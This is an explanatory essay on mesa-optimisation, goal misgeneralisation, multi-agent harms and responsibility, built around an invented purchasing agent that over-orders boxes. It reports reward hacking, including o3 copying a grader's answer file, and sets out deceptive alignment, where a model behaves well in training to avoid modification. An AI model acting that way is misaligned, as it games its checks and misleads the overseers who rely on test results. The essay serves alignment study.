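# Mesa-optimisation, multi-agent interaction and responsibility for harm by AI agents

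## What an agent was supposed to do, and four ways it can depart from it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through other programs. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and deal with customers. Sometimes an agent does something nobody asked for. If that causes harm, someone has to work out why the agent did it and who should be held responsible.

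Machine-learning researchers have offered two explanations, besides ordinary error, for harm by AI agents. Training can leave a model with an objective that differs from the one its makers intended; one form of this is called mesa-optimisation. Or several agents can affect one another in ways that produce an outcome no designer planned. Philosophers and lawyers ask what makes a person or company responsible for such an outcome. The two lines of research are connected because who could have prevented a harm depends on how it came about.

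### An agent and the people around it

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which the model works. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A program called the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. Further software, called the scaffold, gives the model tools such as a web browser or a memory. A chatbot that only returns an answer has no such loop, and a person can read the answer before anything happens. People have fewer chances to step in with an agent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment backed by over 30 countries. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that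 would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy the cardboard boxes it ships its chairs in, and normally spends about £40,000 a month on them. In March the agent orders £130,000 worth of boxes.

An AI laboratory, the developer, trained the model. A software company, the deployer, built a purchasing service around the model and put it into operation. A clerk at the furniture maker is the user, because she gives the agent its tasks. The furniture maker is the agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. A bakery that buys boxes from the same wholesaler found none left in March and lost a week's trade. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call someone in the bakery's position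 a recipient, who experiences the agent's action but had no part in producing it.

Legal texts use some of these words for different people. The European Union's AI Act defines the "deployer" as whoever uses a system "under its authority", which in this case is the furniture maker. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies this definition to recorded incidents. Under the Act, the software company is a "provider" because it sells the system under its own name. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes such system providers from the provider of the underlying model, here the laboratory. Reed and colleagues think the Act's vocabulary is unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a particular use. One organisation can also hold several positions at once. Under the rules in *Whose Risks Count?*, for example, a provider that tests its own system before release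 is also its deployer.

### How training selects a model

Developers train an agent's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model scores well. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs fall from the examples. Later the developer often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded for desirable output and penalised for undesirable output. Human raters may judge the output, or a program may, for instance by checking whether code runs correctly. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' recent skill to reinforcement learning inside the laboratories, including training with automatic checks. The criterion by which training selects a model,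 whether loss or reward, is called the base objective.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe this selection in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Training searches a family of possible models, one for each setting of the weights, for a model *f* with a high score *s*(*f*, *D*) on the training data *D*. Suppose two models, *f*₁ and *f*₂, both score well on *D* but would act differently on later inputs. Their scores do not settle which one the developer gets. That depends on the built-in tendencies of the model and the training method, and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training started. A high score is therefore good evidence about behaviour in conditions like those of training, but much weaker evidence about behaviour in other conditions.

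### What the designers meant, what they wrote, what happened

Two people can disagree about whether an agent did what it was told and both be right, because they mean different things by "what it was told". Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective, or "wishes", is what the designers had in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is what they used to build the system. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is what best describes what the system then does.

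The furniture maker's wish was to have enough boxes at a fair price without tying up cash. The agent's behaviour was to place £130,000 of orders. The blueprint is harder to pin down, because several people wrote it at different times. The laboratory set the base objective, perhaps a year earlier and without box orders in mind. The software company wrote the agent's standing instructions and set its permissions. The clerk typed the task. Together, the training objective, instructions, permissions and stated limits make up the specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines the term more broadly, to include the training environment and the training algorithm. An investigator who reads only the clerk's message will miss most of the specification. If nobody gave the agent a spending limit, that omission is a fault in the specification, even if every reward in training was sound.

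There are therefore two ways an agent's behaviour can differ from what its designers wanted. The designers may have written a specification that doesn't capture what they meant, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment when the fault lies in the base objective. Or the specification may be right and the system may depart from it anyway. That can happen for at least three reasons, which call for different evidence and point to different people as responsible.

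### Four explanations for the March order

An investigator should first check whether someone told the agent to order the boxes. The clerk may have done so herself, or an outsider may have planted instructions in a supplier's web page. This kind of attack, known as prompt injection, can make an agent act against its user's intentions. If neither happened, four explanations remain.

**The objective was written wrongly.** Suppose the software company trained the agent further and rewarded it for the discount it obtained against list price. The biggest discounts come with the biggest orders, so the agent bought more than three months' supply at once. It also favoured suppliers with inflated list prices, since a discount from an inflated price earns the same reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well on the objective without achieving what the objective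 was for. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt for ever. Specification gaming is the broader term for any case where a system satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often language-model agents take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available. He gave 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, multi-step data tasks in a closed environment. One task was to pick out certain records from a large log file, which takes about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3,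 which has the same architecture and pre-training as R1-Zero. The cause of the difference therefore lies after pre-training, but it cannot be narrowed to reinforcement learning because the two models differ in all of their later training. When Thaman closed off loopholes in the environment, exploit rates fell by 87.7% in relative terms and the agents solved as many tasks as before.

The samples are modest, with 40 stand-alone tasks and 35 chains of tasks for each model, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from rates measured across models. The two comparisons are still useful for questions of responsibility because they involve different people. Large differences in the rate of cheating were associated both with the developer's choices in training and with the care taken in setting up the task, which might be somebody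 else's job.

**The agent lacked the skill.** Some items in the wholesaler's catalogue are sold in bundles of 25 boxes, and the agent mistook a bundle for a single box. The reward was correct, and the agent was in effect trying to buy the right quantity. Such failures are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists invented facts, basic reasoning errors, misuse of tools and breakdowns on unfamiliar inputs, and finds that no combination of methods yet provides the reliability that critical uses need.

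**Training instilled a different objective.** Suppose instead that the laboratory trained the model in simulated companies whose sales always grew. Keeping the warehouse full and meeting demand at least cost earned the same reward there, because every box found a use sooner or later. In February the furniture maker dropped a range of chairs. The agent went on buying boxes for it, and bought them well: it compared quotes, chased late deliveries and got good terms. The reward would have penalised useless stock, but the situation never came up in training. An aim that a model acquires in training and that guides its behaviour is a learned objective, and when the model keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to the wrong aim, researchers speak of goal misgeneralisation. (If the model also searches internally among possible plans for those that best serve an objective it represents,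 it is a mesa-optimiser.)

Goal misgeneralisation differs from a lack of skill in that the agent remains competent. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a simulated world where a partner usually showed the way. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully avoided every obstacle and followed that partner, collecting repeated penalties. The reward had never depended on following anyone. The agent lost more points by following the partner than by getting stuck, because it stopped losing points once it was stuck.

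**Several agents interacted.** The wholesaler also sets its prices with an agent, which raises them when orders speed up. The furniture maker's agent treats rising prices as a sign of coming shortage and orders ahead. Each order raises the price, which leads the furniture maker's agent to place its next order sooner. Both agents work as their designers intended, and neither would have produced the March bill alone. Such an outcome is an interaction effect. Reid and colleagues count any set of agents as a multi-agent system if its members can affect what the others do or know, whether through messages or a shared file. They note that the behaviour of such a system can't be fully predicted from the design of any single agent.

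A stricter standard for blaming the interaction comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. It reserves the term "structural risks" for harms that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The price spiral does not qualify, because a spending cap on the furniture maker's agent would have ended it. So a harm can arise from agents interacting even when someone could have stopped it. The paper also warns that its risk areas overlap, and so do the four explanations here. For example, an agent that had learned to value full warehouses would make the price spiral worse.

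### Who could have prevented it

If the discount reward was the cause, the software company could have prevented the order by rewarding something closer to what its customer wanted. If the agent misread the bundles, the software company could have tested it on real catalogues, and the laboratory could have disclosed the weakness if it knew of it. If the cause was a learned objective, only the laboratory could have put shrinking companies into the training data, and the clerk would have found nothing wrong with her instructions however carefully she read them. In the price spiral, neither company could see inside the other's agent. The furniture maker could have set a cap and the wholesaler could have slowed its price changes, but each would have needed some reason to expect the other's agent to react as it did.

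Knowledge is spread along the chain in much the same way. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations but do not know how others will use the models. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs and are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users understand their own business best and may know nothing about defects from earlier in the chain.

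A spending cap would have limited the damage under all four explanations, which is an argument for simply holding the furniture maker responsible for setting one, without diagnosing the fault. People do tend to treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes, although the agents in that study did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. The argument has some force where the harm is money and the principal can see the bill. It is much weaker where a single number can't measure the danger, as with an agent that has access to other people's computers. A cap set by one customer also leaves the fault in place for all the others who use the same model. Reed and colleagues take a middle position, in which the organisation using the agent stays primarily responsible, while developers and deployers answer according to their contribution, knowledge,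 control and capacity to prevent the harm.

"Responsible" has three senses in these arguments. Causal responsibility means having brought an outcome about, and attribution means tracing that outcome to particular agents, actions and principals. Moral responsibility means deserving blame. Legal responsibility means being answerable in law. The March order shows how these can differ. The agent emptied the wholesaler's shelves and so helped to cause the bakery's loss, but few people would blame a program, and the bakery may have no legal claim on anybody, because buying up stock is not ordinarily a legal wrong. The wholesaler may be able to hold the furniture maker to the order even if nobody at the furniture maker did anything blameworthy. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other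 party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

Ordinary people also separate these questions, though not always as a lawyer would. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a user, an AI system and a developer separately on causality, blame and foreseeability (roughly, whether one should have expected the harm). When the AI had moderate rather than low agency, ratings of cause and blame changed for both the user and the AI, but foreseeability ratings for the AI did not differ significantly. Adding a developer to the story lowered the ratings of the user and left those of the AI largely unchanged. An incident report that omits the developer may therefore lead readers to judge the user more harshly.

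## How training can produce a system with an objective of its own

One explanation for the March order was that training had left the purchasing agent with an aim nobody chose, to keep the warehouse full. The usual account of how that could happen is theoretical and several years older than today's agents. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimisation" and asked when training will produce a model that is itself an optimiser, and what that model will optimise for. They called their work speculative and thought the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

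### Search inside the model

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works internally, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. Similarly, training gives an image classifier a low error rate, but the classifier does not normally run a search of its own.

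Training is an optimiser by this definition, because it searches through possible weights for those that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the model it finds also searches, that model is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). The term describes the kind of algorithm the network as a whole runs, not a second agent hidden inside it. A mesa-optimiser chooses among outputs by a criterion called its mesa-objective, which is not written by a programmer but is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

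A mesa-objective is different from a behavioural objective, which is what a system appears to be optimising. In principle, an observer could recover the behavioural objective by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the system's behaviour. Everything has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, since even the bottle cap can be described as optimising for behaving like a bottle cap. The distinction limits what an investigator can conclude from records. Order logs could show that the purchasing agent acted as if it valued a full warehouse, but not that it compared plans and scored each one by how full the warehouse would be. A collection of habits, such as requesting quotes whenever a shelf is half empty, might produce the same orders.

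The paper uses humans to illustrate how the two levels can have different objectives. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness, and some of them have brains that plan. People plan for food, comfort and company, and some decide not to have children, which reduces their genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

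Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while outer alignment concerns whether the base objective captures what the designers meant. Developers directly control only the base objective, which shapes the model only during training. After that, a mesa-optimiser acts on its mesa-objective alone.

### Why training might favour search

Many tasks don't need search. A short list of rules is enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training need not produce anything more elaborate. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be worthwhile where situations vary so much that the model keeps encountering new ones, and they built a small mathematical model of the trade-off.

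The model measures optimisation in bits. One bit halves the set of candidate policies (a policy is a complete pattern of responses), so ten bits single out one policy in 1,024. Suppose a purchasing agent will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has *P* bits to spend. Training can spend them on tuning the agent's responses directly, but then it has to divide them among the *N* situations. Alternatively, it can spend some of them, *f*(*x*), on building a search procedure that supplies *x* bits of optimisation whenever the agent runs. The search procedure works on whatever situation is at hand, so nothing has to be divided. Each situation then gets its share of the tuning plus the full *x* bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the value of *x* that makes the total largest:

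*x*\* = argmax over *x* of [ (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* ]

Suppose *P* = 10,000 and building search uses *f*(*x*) = *x*² of that budget, a function chosen here only for illustration. The total stops rising where 1 − 2*x*/*N* = 0, so the best *x* is *N*/2, up to a limit of 100, where building search uses the whole budget.

| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*\*) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation from tuning alone |
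|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With ten kinds of situation, search adds 0.25 per cent to the total. With a hundred it adds 25 per cent, and with two hundred it doubles the total and uses up the whole training budget. In general, training should keep building search until one more bit of search takes *N* bits of training, because that bit will help in all *N* kinds of situation.

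Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". It assumes that no two situations share a useful response, but in purchasing, comparing three quotes helps in almost every situation. It also assumes that the cost of building search does not depend on *N*, and that a bit of tuning is worth as much as a bit of search. The value of *N* also depends on how finely one divides up the world.

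Choosing *x*² also assumes that the first bit of search takes almost nothing to produce. Suppose instead that search needs 3,000 bits of groundwork before it works at all. With a hundred kinds of situation and *x* = 50, each situation gets (10,000 − 3,000 − 2,500)/100 + 50 = 95 bits. Tuning alone gives each 100 bits, so training would do better without search.

Groundwork also affects whether training can reach a search algorithm at all, which Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Training methods such as gradient descent change the weights in small steps that tend to improve the score, so they can reach a search algorithm only if the score rises more or less steadily along the way. This may not happen, because a partly built search algorithm may score no better than none. Larger and more flexible models can represent more algorithms, which makes a workable path more likely to exist.

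Training tends to favour models with short descriptions. This pushes towards search, because a search procedure can be much shorter than the behaviour it generates. For example, if a model has to find its way through one long and complicated maze, a general method for solving mazes is shorter to describe than a list of every turn. Training might therefore produce a model that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because it rewards a model for storing answers instead of working them out.

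Developers control some of these factors. The paper suggests that they could make mesa-optimisers less likely by training on narrow tasks, or by supplying a hand-written search procedure so that the network has less need to develop its own. It also suggests that learning to predict people may encourage search, because people plan, and the mechanisms a network uses to model their planning might also let it plan. This reasoning applies to models trained on human writing.

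The paper's remarks about machine learning describe the field as it was in 2019. Developers then typically spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which favoured ready-made heuristics over search, and the best programs for chess and Go relied on tree search that programmers had written by hand. The paper described a network that carries information from one training episode to the next as completely hypothetical. Many agents now have memory that lasts beyond a single task, though the scaffold usually provides it from outside the network. Models also train on far more varied material. By the paper's reasoning, these changes favour search, but only experiments on actual networks can show whether it occurs.

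The 2019 paper left open the possibility that mesa-optimisers are very unlikely to occur in advanced systems. Some later writers have been more confident that they will occur. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists compression and task complexity among the pressures that "render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems".

### Why the objective may be the wrong one

Suppose training does produce a model that searches. It selects that model by its outputs, and the objective behind the outputs affects the score only through them. Write *B* for the base objective, *M* for the mesa-objective, *θ* for the model's weights and *π*(*θ*) for the policy those weights produce. If the model always finds the best policy by its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues describe the arrangement with two nested searches:

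*θ*\* = argmax over *θ* of E[ *B*(*π*(*θ*)) ]

where *π*(*θ*) = argmax over *π* of E[ *M*(*π* | *θ*) ]

E stands for the expected score. Training picks the weights whose policy scores best on *B*, and the model picks the policy that scores best on *M*. *M* does not appear in the first line, so two models with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave alike in training.

In the paper's example, an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors in training are red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red yields the same scores on these mazes. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may go to the door or, with equal skill, to a red object. Researchers call this problem unidentifiability, meaning that the training data fit more than one objective.

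More informative data do not always help. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A model that maximises button presses and a model that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The data distinguish the two objectives, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press. But the two models behave identically, so selection by output cannot favour the one with the right objective.

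A developer can try to separate the candidate objectives by training on situations where they favour different actions, such as mazes with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to become very hard for complicated objectives. If training finds objectives with shorter descriptions more easily, the developer has to rule out every wrong objective that is shorter than the right one. The number of shorter objectives grows exponentially with the length of the right one, and reaches about a million when the right one takes 20 bits to state.

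Training can also be expected to favour a wrong objective in some cases, because a proxy can take less computation to pursue. The paper gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Real children simply dislike pain, because evolution has in effect done the calculation in advance, leaving the brain free for other things. Training can similarly give a model an objective that is easier to compute than the base objective and usually goes along with it. So although a penalty on running time makes search less likely to develop, it also makes any search that does develop more likely to serve a proxy.

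### Three cleaning robots

A mesa-optimiser is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective both on past training data and in new conditions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but would differ elsewhere. The paper divides pseudo-alignment into proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment, and illustrates most of these with robots whose base objective is a clean floor.

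Two cleaning robots illustrate proxy alignment. The first robot's mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping leaves the floor clean as a side effect, so the robot scores well in training. If it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again. The second robot's mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training it cleans the floor as a means to that objective, because the dust there is the easiest to find. In a house with potted plants, it also vacuums up the soil.

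The dust collector resembles the bag-puncturing vacuum cleaner described earlier, whose designers had rewarded the wrong thing, but the dust collector was rewarded for a clean floor. An investigator watching either robot could not tell whether its designers had made that mistake without reading the training objective.

Approximate alignment arises when a network cannot represent the base objective exactly and learns a close approximation instead. For example, a purchasing model might learn a rough version of "adequate stock" that works for common box sizes but fails for rare ones.

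In suboptimality alignment, a model with the wrong objective behaves well because of a mistake or limitation in its reasoning. The third robot's mesa-objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans diligently. Once it learns that the dirt has only moved elsewhere, it has no reason to keep cleaning. In a more realistic version, the model could achieve its mesa-objective through a simple strategy that also suits the designers or a complicated one that does not. It uses the simple strategy until it has run for long enough to work out the other.

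Suboptimality alignment makes the cause of a failure harder to find. An agent can change its behaviour because it has more information or more time to think, even if its surroundings and weights stay the same. A deployer who connects a well-behaved agent to a new database might trigger a failure that originated in training. In the March case, the aim of keeping the warehouse full would count as proxy alignment if the agent really was searching among plans, because in training a full warehouse met demand as a side effect.

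### Good behaviour as a means to something else

In all these cases the model scores well in training without taking account of training itself. Hubinger and colleagues also considered what they call deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as though it had the base objective because it predicts that training would otherwise modify it.

They illustrate it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can modify the robot only after the first two. If the robot goes to B in either of those, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three rounds. A robot that knows all this does better by its own objective if it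 goes to A in the first two rounds.

The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The model's objective extends beyond the next change to its weights. Otherwise it has no stake in what training does to it.
2. The model can represent the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end, because training will stop or because the model can do something to stop it.

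The second condition is easier for a language model to meet than it was for the systems of 2019, because its training text includes much of what people have written about how developers train AI. The first is harder to assess. Hubinger and colleagues thought it most plausible where the training itself requires planning across episodes. They also saw a pressure against it, because a model that keeps looking for the right moment to change course has less computation left for its task, but they could not say how much computation this would take.

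If deceptive alignment occurs, good test results lose much of their value as evidence, because the model is adapting its behaviour to the test. A developer who relied on those results might later look careless without having been so. Researchers disagree sharply about how seriously to take this possibility. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gave a probability of roughly 25% that a certain kind of future model would perform well in training largely as part of a strategy for gaining power later. His estimate is personal and assumes a goal-directed model of somewhat more than human ability that understands its own situation and has trained on long, varied, real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, suggested a probability of 0.1% or less that such scheming would emerge spontaneously in future systems.

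### Whether counting objectives tells us anything

Much of that disagreement is about an inference that also appears in the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that when many objectives fit the training data, there are many more ways to be pseudo-aligned than robustly aligned, so most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. In Carlsmith's version, a model could have any of a very wide range of goals, scheme, and still earn high reward, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward.

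Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They consider a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a function that fits the 992 examples can give any answers to the rest. The share of such functions that get even half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard software to calculate. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would have almost no chance of generalising, but networks trained on this problem do generalise.

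Networks can fit their training examples and still fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on others. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. In one demonstration, ordinary training passed among many such bad solutions and still reached a solution with 98.5% accuracy on new data. The existence of many bad solutions therefore doesn't make training likely to find one.

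Hubinger has answered that the essay makes a basic mathematical mistake by counting functions, when it should count the ways a network can implement them. For example, if a memory has 1,000 bits and a program that draws a straight line through the data takes 100, the other 900 can hold anything without affecting the result, which gives 2⁹⁰⁰ versions of the program. A program that memorises every data point might take 600 bits, which leaves 400 free and gives 2⁴⁰⁰ versions. The straight-line program has 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many versions, so this way of counting correctly predicts that the model will generalise.

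The argument then depends on which objectives are simple to implement. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that the answer is still worrying, because an instruction to pursue whatever goal the leftover bits encode is shorter than an instruction to pursue a particular goal, such as being helpful. Training would ordinarily remove most of the resulting goals. But if a model can already plan far ahead and understands that it is in training, almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well for the time being. Byrnes accepts that for models that cannot scheme like this, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger.

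This reply makes the counting argument depend on an assumption about what counts as simple in training, and nobody has established that real networks resemble the 1,000-bit memory. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on the same forum, illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is one third if you pick two random points on the circumference, one half if you pick a random point along a radius, and one quarter if you pick a random midpoint inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies the procedure. The post accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the counting procedure is from how developers train models. It draws a comparison with evolution, which readily produced legs even though hardly any of the DNA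 sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs.

That middle position seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of unidentifiability. The red-door agent's scores fit two objectives, however likely each may be. A developer therefore can't use high scores to prove that its model had the intended objective, and someone harmed by the model can't prove that it didn't by listing other objectives it might have had. Both need evidence of what the situations in that model's training had in common and what the developer varied.

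### Whether reward becomes the goal

A separate objection is that a model trained on reward may not come to seek reward. When an action earns a high reward, the training program adjusts the weights to strengthen the computations that led to it, but the model may never receive the reward as an input. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the adjustments strengthen its ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. They don't require it to have any concept of reward. Given the choice between tidying a room and pressing a button that registers reward, the robot might well tidy the room.

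*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted for other researchers to answer, traces this argument to an essay by the researcher who writes as TurnTrout. It also reports a reply from the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target. One reason to take the reply seriously is that the rule for adjusting a network's weights does not determine what the trained network will do. Simple reinforcement could produce a network that makes plans and ranks them by the reward it predicts. Language models also have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already do some reasoning about how to get it, which training could then strengthen.

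The objection weakens the 2019 account less than it might seem to, because Hubinger and colleagues never assumed that the mesa-objective would be the reward. Their concern was that it might be something else. The objection does mean, however, that reward hacking does not by itself show that a model was pursuing reward for its own sake. A coding agent that copies the expected answers into its program may have learned to make tests pass, or to finish quickly.

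### Whether there is a single objective to find

Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that a trained model need have any underlying goal. They think it learns many responses to particular circumstances, and that people use the word "goal" to summarise the pattern. They compare the search for a model's true goal with an old puzzle about frogs. In a pond where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog does equally well whether it snaps at flies or at black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there must be a fact about which of the two the frog aims at, and that natural selection could not explain it. Belrose and Pope think no such precise fact exists.

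They make a similar point about models that do search. A hospital system might use a language model to propose several plans for an operation and a second program to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice suit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimate. This system searches and has an explicit objective, but it would not plot to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, however many plans it compared. It would be more likely to exploit flaws in the estimate, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. On this view, finding an objective inside a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave than one might expect from the word "objective". Hubinger and colleagues had conceded part of this in a footnote, where they said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing a goal coherently.

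The frog argument is weaker when the surroundings change. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, but a deployer may use the model in situations that training did not include. In a pond full of floating black seeds, what the frog snaps at matters a great deal, whether or not it has a precise aim. Similarly, it matters whether the furniture maker's agent keeps buying boxes for a discontinued range of chairs. An investigator can find that out by running the agent in a simulated company with falling sales, without deciding whether the agent has a goal. To show that it is a mesa-optimiser, the investigator would have to look inside the network.

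## Testing whether a deployed agent pursued an objective of its own

Suppose the furniture maker's agent compared several possible orders before it placed the big one in March. The comparison could have happened in the software around the model, in text the model wrote before acting, or inside the network. An investigator has to look for different evidence in each place.

### Where an agent can search

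The purchasing service might use the model to draft five orders, score each with a small program that forecasts stock levels, and place the one with the highest score. The search and its objective are then in code that the software company wrote. The investigator can read the scoring rule and rerun it on the logged drafts. If the rule favours full shelves, the fault is in the specification, and the model's training may not have contributed.

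Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and they can use that text to search through options. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) analyse a simple case in which a model has to find a route through a network of one-way links. It follows one branch until it gets stuck, then returns to the last junction and tries another, writing down every point it visits. They prove that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) needs only two layers to do this efficiently. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least three, it can also check which branches lead to the target within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps before it writes anything. This is five steps for five layers and 129 for ten. If the target is close enough, a deeper transformer can therefore go straight to the right branch, and the transcript will not include the alternatives. An investigator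 can read the written search if the provider kept it, but the model may have done some of its searching without writing it down.

A search inside the network consists of activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on, so it leaves no text. Activations disappear after a run unless someone saves them, and an investigator needs the model's weights and the exact inputs to recover them. Only this kind of search is mesa-optimisation in the strict sense, because the definition concerns the algorithm that the network itself runs.

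### A network that plans its moves

Researchers have studied internal planning most closely in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Most of this work is on DRC, a small network that runs its three layers three times before each move. It learns by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Even so, it solves more puzzles if experimenters make it wait a few steps before its first move.

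Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that relied on complicated habits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the internal workings of one of these agents. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

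The experimenters began with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about its own future moves. Together, the predictions formed a map of intended routes. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps, the map predicted its later moves better.

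Finally, Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed the agent's behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They altered the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never use and the start of the long route as its next move. In the layer where this worked best, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% after alterations of similar size in random directions. The network was therefore using the routes that the probes had found.

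An agent can have a plan without having searched for it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Their probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They tested whether the representations it read affected behaviour, using difficult puzzles rather than purpose-built ones, and their interventions took effect less often. Changing the direction the network represented for a box changed the box's movement in 49.3% of cases on average, while doing the same for the agent's own direction worked in 7.1%. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared their values, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

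The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times, so it seems to have been gaining time to plan. Someone with only a log of its moves might have mistaken the circling for a malfunction.

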